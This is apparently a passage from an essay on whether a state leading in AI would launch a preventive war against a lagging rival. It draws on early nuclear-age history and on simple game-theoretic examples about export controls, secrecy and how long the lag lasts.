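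But other officials wanted a bargain because they expected the Soviet Union to catch up. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought in September 1945 that the United States couldn't keep the science secret for long and should approach Moscow about controlling the bomb together. The following year, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

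The United States also tried to lengthen its lead without fighting. Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information in 1946, even with Britain, and the American and British governments tried to buy up the world's supply of good uranium ore. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. His estimate and the CIA's shorter one made preventive war seem unnecessary, or at least not urgent. The Soviet Union had its bomb before the CIA thought the danger was close.

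Officials discussed preventive war more seriously after the Soviet test than before. In April 1950, NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, considered the option and rejected it. It estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. It also judged that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

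That August, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. President Truman rejected the idea in a broadcast a week later, calling preventive war a weapon of dictators. Matthews left the next year to become ambassador to Ireland. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

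The idea of preventive war came back after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State the next month that, if deterrence became too expensive to sustain, the government might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering whether to bring on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this was contrary to American principles. Eisenhower asked his officers what they would do, if they won, with a ruined, starving country stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By early 1955 he had approved a policy that rejected preventive war.

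The leader had a real motive to attack, and a president took it seriously enough to put it in writing, but no president came close to ordering an attack. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that a leader will attack merely because its lead is temporary. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the military objection, that the bombs of 1950 couldn't defeat the rival, would no longer apply if AI could disarm a rival. There would still be the moral objection and the problem of what to do with a defeated country.

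Two later crises show how the United States treated rivals that were catching up. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case in which Washington risked nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. But the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and the Soviet missiles in Cuba would mainly have narrowed its lead. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that some advisers wanted. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test its first atomic bomb than make an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites. They decided this even though the attack would have been far smaller than a war with the Soviet Union and China couldn't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. China tested the bomb a month later.

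### Protecting a lead without going to war

A leader that wants to keep its advantage will presumably try less drastic measures before attacking. The United States can restrict access to chips, as it did with the November 2026 rule on renting them abroad. Its companies can make their models harder to distil, guard their weights and keep their best systems private. Its intelligence agencies could also sabotage Chinese training runs, as in Root's basic game.

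These measures reduce the leader's own motive for war by making its lead seem safer, much as the uranium purchases did in the 1940s. But they also weaken the confidence that may be keeping the lagging state from attacking. In the worked example, the United States would attack if both governments put China's chance of catching up at 80 percent. If new controls lowered that chance to 50 percent, neither state would attack. If more controls lowered it to 30 percent, China would attack.

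In this example, a moderate amount of denial is best for peace, but the leader has good reason to go further. Every ten-point fall in the follower's chance of catching up is worth about 0.54 to the leader as long as nobody attacks. The leader therefore gains by tightening controls until just before the follower would attack, but it can't observe that point. China would also respond to each measure by building its own chip industry or finding other models to distil. If that worked, Washington would see its lead shrinking again and look for something else to restrict.

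Controls can reduce China's confidence that it will catch up even if they don't slow its engineers. Suppose China is 60 percent sure that it can reproduce a breakthrough and sees a 10 percent chance that the United States will lock in its lead first. Its chance of escaping permanent inferiority is then 54 percent, which is enough for it to hold back. If a new restriction convinces Chinese leaders that Washington is determined to keep them down, and they raise their estimate of the chance of lock-in to 40 percent, their chance of escape falls to 36 percent and China attacks.

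The United States may also run out of peaceful ways to slow China down. Restricting chips works only while China needs foreign ones. If Chinese factories could make all the chips that Chinese developers needed, China would be more confident of catching up just as the United States lost its main peaceful option. American leaders would then have to choose between accepting a close rival and using riskier methods, such as serious sabotage.

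A leader worried that a rival will catch up can also rush. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, the first state to get AGI keeps its monopoly almost indefinitely, so each state is tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this temptation and assumes that the second state gets almost nothing. Fast following could make reckless deployment less likely, because a better outcome for the second state would reduce the pressure to rush, as in Abraham and colleagues' model.

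The loop would be weaker if the leader could tolerate the lagging state catching up. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter the military uses of a rival's AI, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. A country with good defences against a Chinese AGI has less reason to attack to prevent one. An American promise not to attack would reassure China only if, as Patell and Guest point out, even an aggressive government would lose more than it could gain by breaking it.

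### Why the follower might hide its progress

In the worked example, each state decides whether to attack based on its own estimate of China's chance of catching up, and the two estimates can differ. If China puts the chance at 80 percent and the United States puts it at 30 percent, neither attacks. If China puts it at 30 percent and the United States puts it at 80 percent, both have a reason to attack.

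Expectations in the 1940s gave neither side an urgent reason to attack. Moscow expected to have an atomic bomb years sooner than the CIA predicted, so the Soviet Union was confident of catching up and the United States was in no hurry to strike. A lagging state today might try to recreate this situation by showing its AI progress to its own leaders and hiding it from the leading state.

Hiding progress is easier for a government than for a company. Moonshot advertises its improvements because it needs customers and investors. Outsiders test public models, which gives Chinese officials some of their best evidence of their country's progress. In a secret programme, the officials would depend on reports from the people running it, who might be as over-optimistic as Kurchatov was. A public estimate of the lag has the drawback that both governments can read it. If an American agency reports that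 China is eight months behind, the report may discourage Beijing as well as reassure Washington.

Secrecy might also backfire. If the United States discovered a hidden Chinese project nearly level with its own, American officials would wonder what else they had missed and might attack on weak evidence. In a collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster, more transparent race could be safer because states would know what to expect. Her argument applies when the follower is weeks from catching up, since the leading state would have no time to use what it learned. If the follower still needed two years, transparency would let the leading state see how long it had to attack.

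A follower should lose its reason for secrecy once an attack can no longer stop it from catching up. The Soviet Union didn't announce its first atomic test. After Truman revealed it, the official Soviet news agency attributed the explosion to construction work, but also claimed that the Soviet Union had had the secret of the bomb since 1947. The claim was false, but it may have been meant to persuade the Americans that it was already too late to stop the Soviet bomb.

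### When a short lag makes both sides safer

A shorter lag can reduce the risk of war, or it can just make the leader, rather than the lagging state, the one more likely to attack. Which happens depends on how long the leader needs to make its advantage permanent. Suppose it needs 24 months from the breakthrough, and a successful attack by either state would delay the other by six months.

| Follower's lag | What happens without an attack | Who could change the outcome with a six-month delay? |
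| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 months | The leader locks in its lead two years before the follower arrives | Neither |
| 27 months | The leader locks in its lead three months before the follower arrives | The lagging state |
| 20 months | The follower catches up four months before lock-in | The leader |
| 3 months | The follower catches up 21 months before lock-in | Neither |

If the lag shrank from 27 months to 20, the leader would have a reason to attack and the lagging state would no longer have one, so the world might be no safer. If it shrank to three months, neither state could change the outcome with an attack of this kind. The danger is greatest when the two dates are close together, because neither state would know them exactly and both could believe that an attack would be decisive.

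The size of the lead matters as well as its length. If the two states were so close in capability that the follower lost only 0.1 a year by being behind and the leader gained only 0.1 by being ahead, neither would start a war that brought it losses of 2, whatever the chance of catching up. A larger gap gives both a stronger motive to attack, even if it lasts just as long.

China is currently probably a few months to a year behind. Whether it could catch up before the leader locks in an advantage depends on how quickly AI can turn into lasting power, which nobody knows. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, assumed that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. If so, a follower eight months behind should reach AGI long before the leader can lock in its advantage. Weisiger also expects the military advantages of being first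 to be smaller than people assume, which would leave the leader with less to protect.

A fast takeoff could make today's lag dangerous again. If a leader with superintelligence needed only ten months to make its lead permanent, a follower eight months behind would be on course to catch up with two months to spare. The leader would then need to delay the follower by only a little over two months, which a cyberattack might achieve. A lag of two weeks would still be fairly safe, but no published estimate suggests that China can count on staying that close.
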